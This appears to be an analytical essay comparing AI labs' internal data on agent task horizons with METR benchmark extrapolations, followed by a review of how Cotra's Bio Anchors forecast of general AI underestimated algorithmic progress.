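In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts the companies' data into time horizons and finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark trends gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

Naam gets the benchmark estimates from a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, agents at OpenAI would reach any given task length about 22 months later than the benchmark trend implies.

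Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation. The METR chart that Naam reproduces ends with Claude Mythos Preview at an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure. However, the agents in OpenAI's data may be stronger than Mythos Preview.

Another part of the gaps may come from differences in the expertise of the people whose working time is estimated. METR's human testers are skilled programmers but often not experts in the exact problem, and Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times faster. A task that OpenAI's classifier estimates at one hour for an experienced insider could then be a ten-hour task in METR's data. A full tenfold correction would cut the gaps to 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold, and the delay at OpenAI to about seven months. But OpenAI describes its times only as estimates for "a human", so it's unclear how much of the correction applies.

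Naam also adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards, because researchers sometimes set ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. These problems lower the measured success rate, as faulty benchmark tasks do. If one task in 20 is impossible, for example, a success rate of 80% falls to 76%. Naam does not mention a similar adjustment to the Google figure, so the difference between 16 and 9 minutes is poor evidence that OpenAI's agents are better.

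METR and the AI Futures Project had both anticipated this kind of objection. Naam acknowledges that METR knew its times could differ from experts' times, and that *AI 2027* used METR's task lengths while warning that real work might differ considerably. He puts the gap in the original scenario at more than 100-fold. METR's November update, which has longer and more open-ended tasks, partly addresses the underlying problem. The gap remains, but neither group claimed that an eight-hour benchmark task was equivalent to a researcher's working day.

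### Why the success rate matters

Naam argues that the gap is growing as well as large, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends predict. OpenAI's published figures for March and October allow a rough check at two success rates.

The check represents each range of task lengths by its geometric midpoint, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. It then draws METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month. In October, for example, doubling the task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.46.

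| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

When measured at a 50% success rate, agents at OpenAI improved about as fast as METR's benchmark trends, whose doubling times range from about 3 to 6.5 months depending on the starting year. At an 80% success rate, they barely improved. Whether progress on real work is falling behind progress on benchmarks may therefore depend on the success rate used.

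One explanation is that agents got better at long tasks but still fail some short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a kind of work they do badly. At October's slope, the difference between monitoring training runs and writing code for running models corresponds to a 39-fold difference in task length. Part of that difference may be because the monitoring tasks are shorter.

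The 50% row is much more reliable than the 80% row because the 80% row extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those it is based on. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be under 10 minutes. Across that range, the 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours. So the match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, especially since his figure includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't.

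The gap to the benchmarks is also smaller at 50% success than at 80%. METR's 50% horizon for Mythos Preview was at least four times its 80% horizon. If the ratio is four for OpenAI's agents, Naam's benchmark estimate of nine hours at 80% success corresponds to about 35 hours at 50%, which is 16 times the 2.2 hours in the table.

All these figures come from OpenAI, which can choose what to emphasise. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with an 80% horizon of minutes, because OpenAI's definition allows human direction and sets no success rate. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

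### Short tasks and large effects

Agents with a 16-minute horizon can still have a real effect on research. By October, researchers at OpenAI were running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days per person per day. A researcher who can check results easily may gain a lot from agents that often fail. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

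But preference and usage don't measure progress. Researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models, even where agents helped develop them. TechRadar notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. OpenAI itself expects research to speed up less than its activity figures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

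Even measuring how much time AI saves has become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that developers now run several agents on different tasks at once, so the time they spend on one task is no longer well defined.

Google's finding of no significant acceleration also contrasts with METR's conclusion that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Task horizons can't settle the disagreement, because two companies whose agents have the same horizon could benefit very differently if one spends less on checking the agents' work or has more compute for the experiments they suggest.

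### From compute to general AI

Claims about general AI extend the assumption from research tasks to nearly all work. When METR published its first time-horizon study in March 2025, many readers took it as confirmation that AI able to replace most remote workers was less than five years away. Second Thoughts objected that the study provided little evidence about such AI, apart from some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

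The best-known forecast of general AI from the early 2020s, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, compared the compute that general AI might need with the compute that developers could afford. It didn't measure progress by benchmark scores. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, explains the method.

Cotra first estimated the compute requirement using several comparisons with biology, such as the idea that an AI as capable as a person might need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. She combined these "anchors" in a weighted average.

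She then estimated how fast developers would approach that requirement. The largest model in 2020, GPT-3, had taken about 10^23 FLOP. More spending and cheaper chips would raise the amount of compute available, and better algorithms would make each operation more useful. Together these give the growth of effective compute, which is real compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In simplified form:

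years to wait = log(compute required / compute available) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

The median date was in the early 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated model in which AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra had shortened her own forecast to about 2040 by 2022.

### Which inputs held up

In 2025, John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data for 2020–2025 and its projections for the next few years. Astral Codex Ten applies most of the results to Cotra's model too.

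Cotra and Davidson were close on the growth in spending and the falling price of compute, so they largely anticipated the boom in data centres. Both left out a smaller factor, the increase in how long companies train their largest models. Their serious error was to assume that algorithms would become only about 1.3 times as efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI estimates 3.0 times. Combined with real compute growing 3.6 times a year, Epoch AI's estimate implies that effective compute grows nearly 11 times a year.

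Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's study of image-recognition models. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, with 1/44 of the compute. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for general AI, because researchers can work directly towards a narrow, well-defined benchmark but not towards an ability that no system has yet.

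Cotra corrected for the same worry about benchmarks and real tasks that runs through Naam's comparison, but the correction made her estimate worse. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while frontier models still had much more room to improve. Her estimate would have been too low even without the correction, since 1.7x is only about a third of the way from 1.3x to 3.0x on a logarithmic scale. She had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

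### How the error moves the date

A simplified example shows how much the date depends on this input. Suppose general AI needs a trillion times more effective compute than the largest model had at the start of 2020, and all growth rates stay constant. The table compares the two estimates of algorithmic progress at Epoch AI's rate of growth in real compute and at half that rate. The slower rate might be closer to a long-run average if companies can't keep raising their spending so fast.

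| Growth in real compute | Algorithms improve 1.3x a year | Algorithms improve 3.0x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6x a year | 2037 | 2031 |
| 1.8x a year | 2052 | 2036 |

The error in algorithmic progress delays the forecast date by 6 years if real compute grows quickly and by 16 if it grows slowly. If both growth rates are too low, the forecast is 21 years late. Cotra's model used a range of requirements and a more detailed spending path, so these figures don't recalculate its dates. But they show how a forecaster could be right about the importance of compute and still miss the date by about two decades.

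Epoch AI's rates could also be wrong. The 3.6x annual growth in real compute is below Epoch AI's estimate of 5x for frontier language models since 2020, possibly because Crox's comparison also uses projections. At 5x, the earliest date in the table would move from 2031 to 2030. The table also leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research. Astral Codex Ten thought this speed-up had barely begun, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that may no longer be true.

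Nobody has built general AI yet, so the 2050s forecast hasn't been proven wrong the way a missed benchmark forecast has. Astral Codex Ten calls it about 20 years too late because most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but those could be wrong too. The compute requirement is also untested. The retrospective finds the anchors plausible based on an impression of how far AI has come since 2020. In the simplified example, a requirement 1,000 times higher would delay general AI by about 3 years at the table's fastest growth rate and by 8 years at its slowest.
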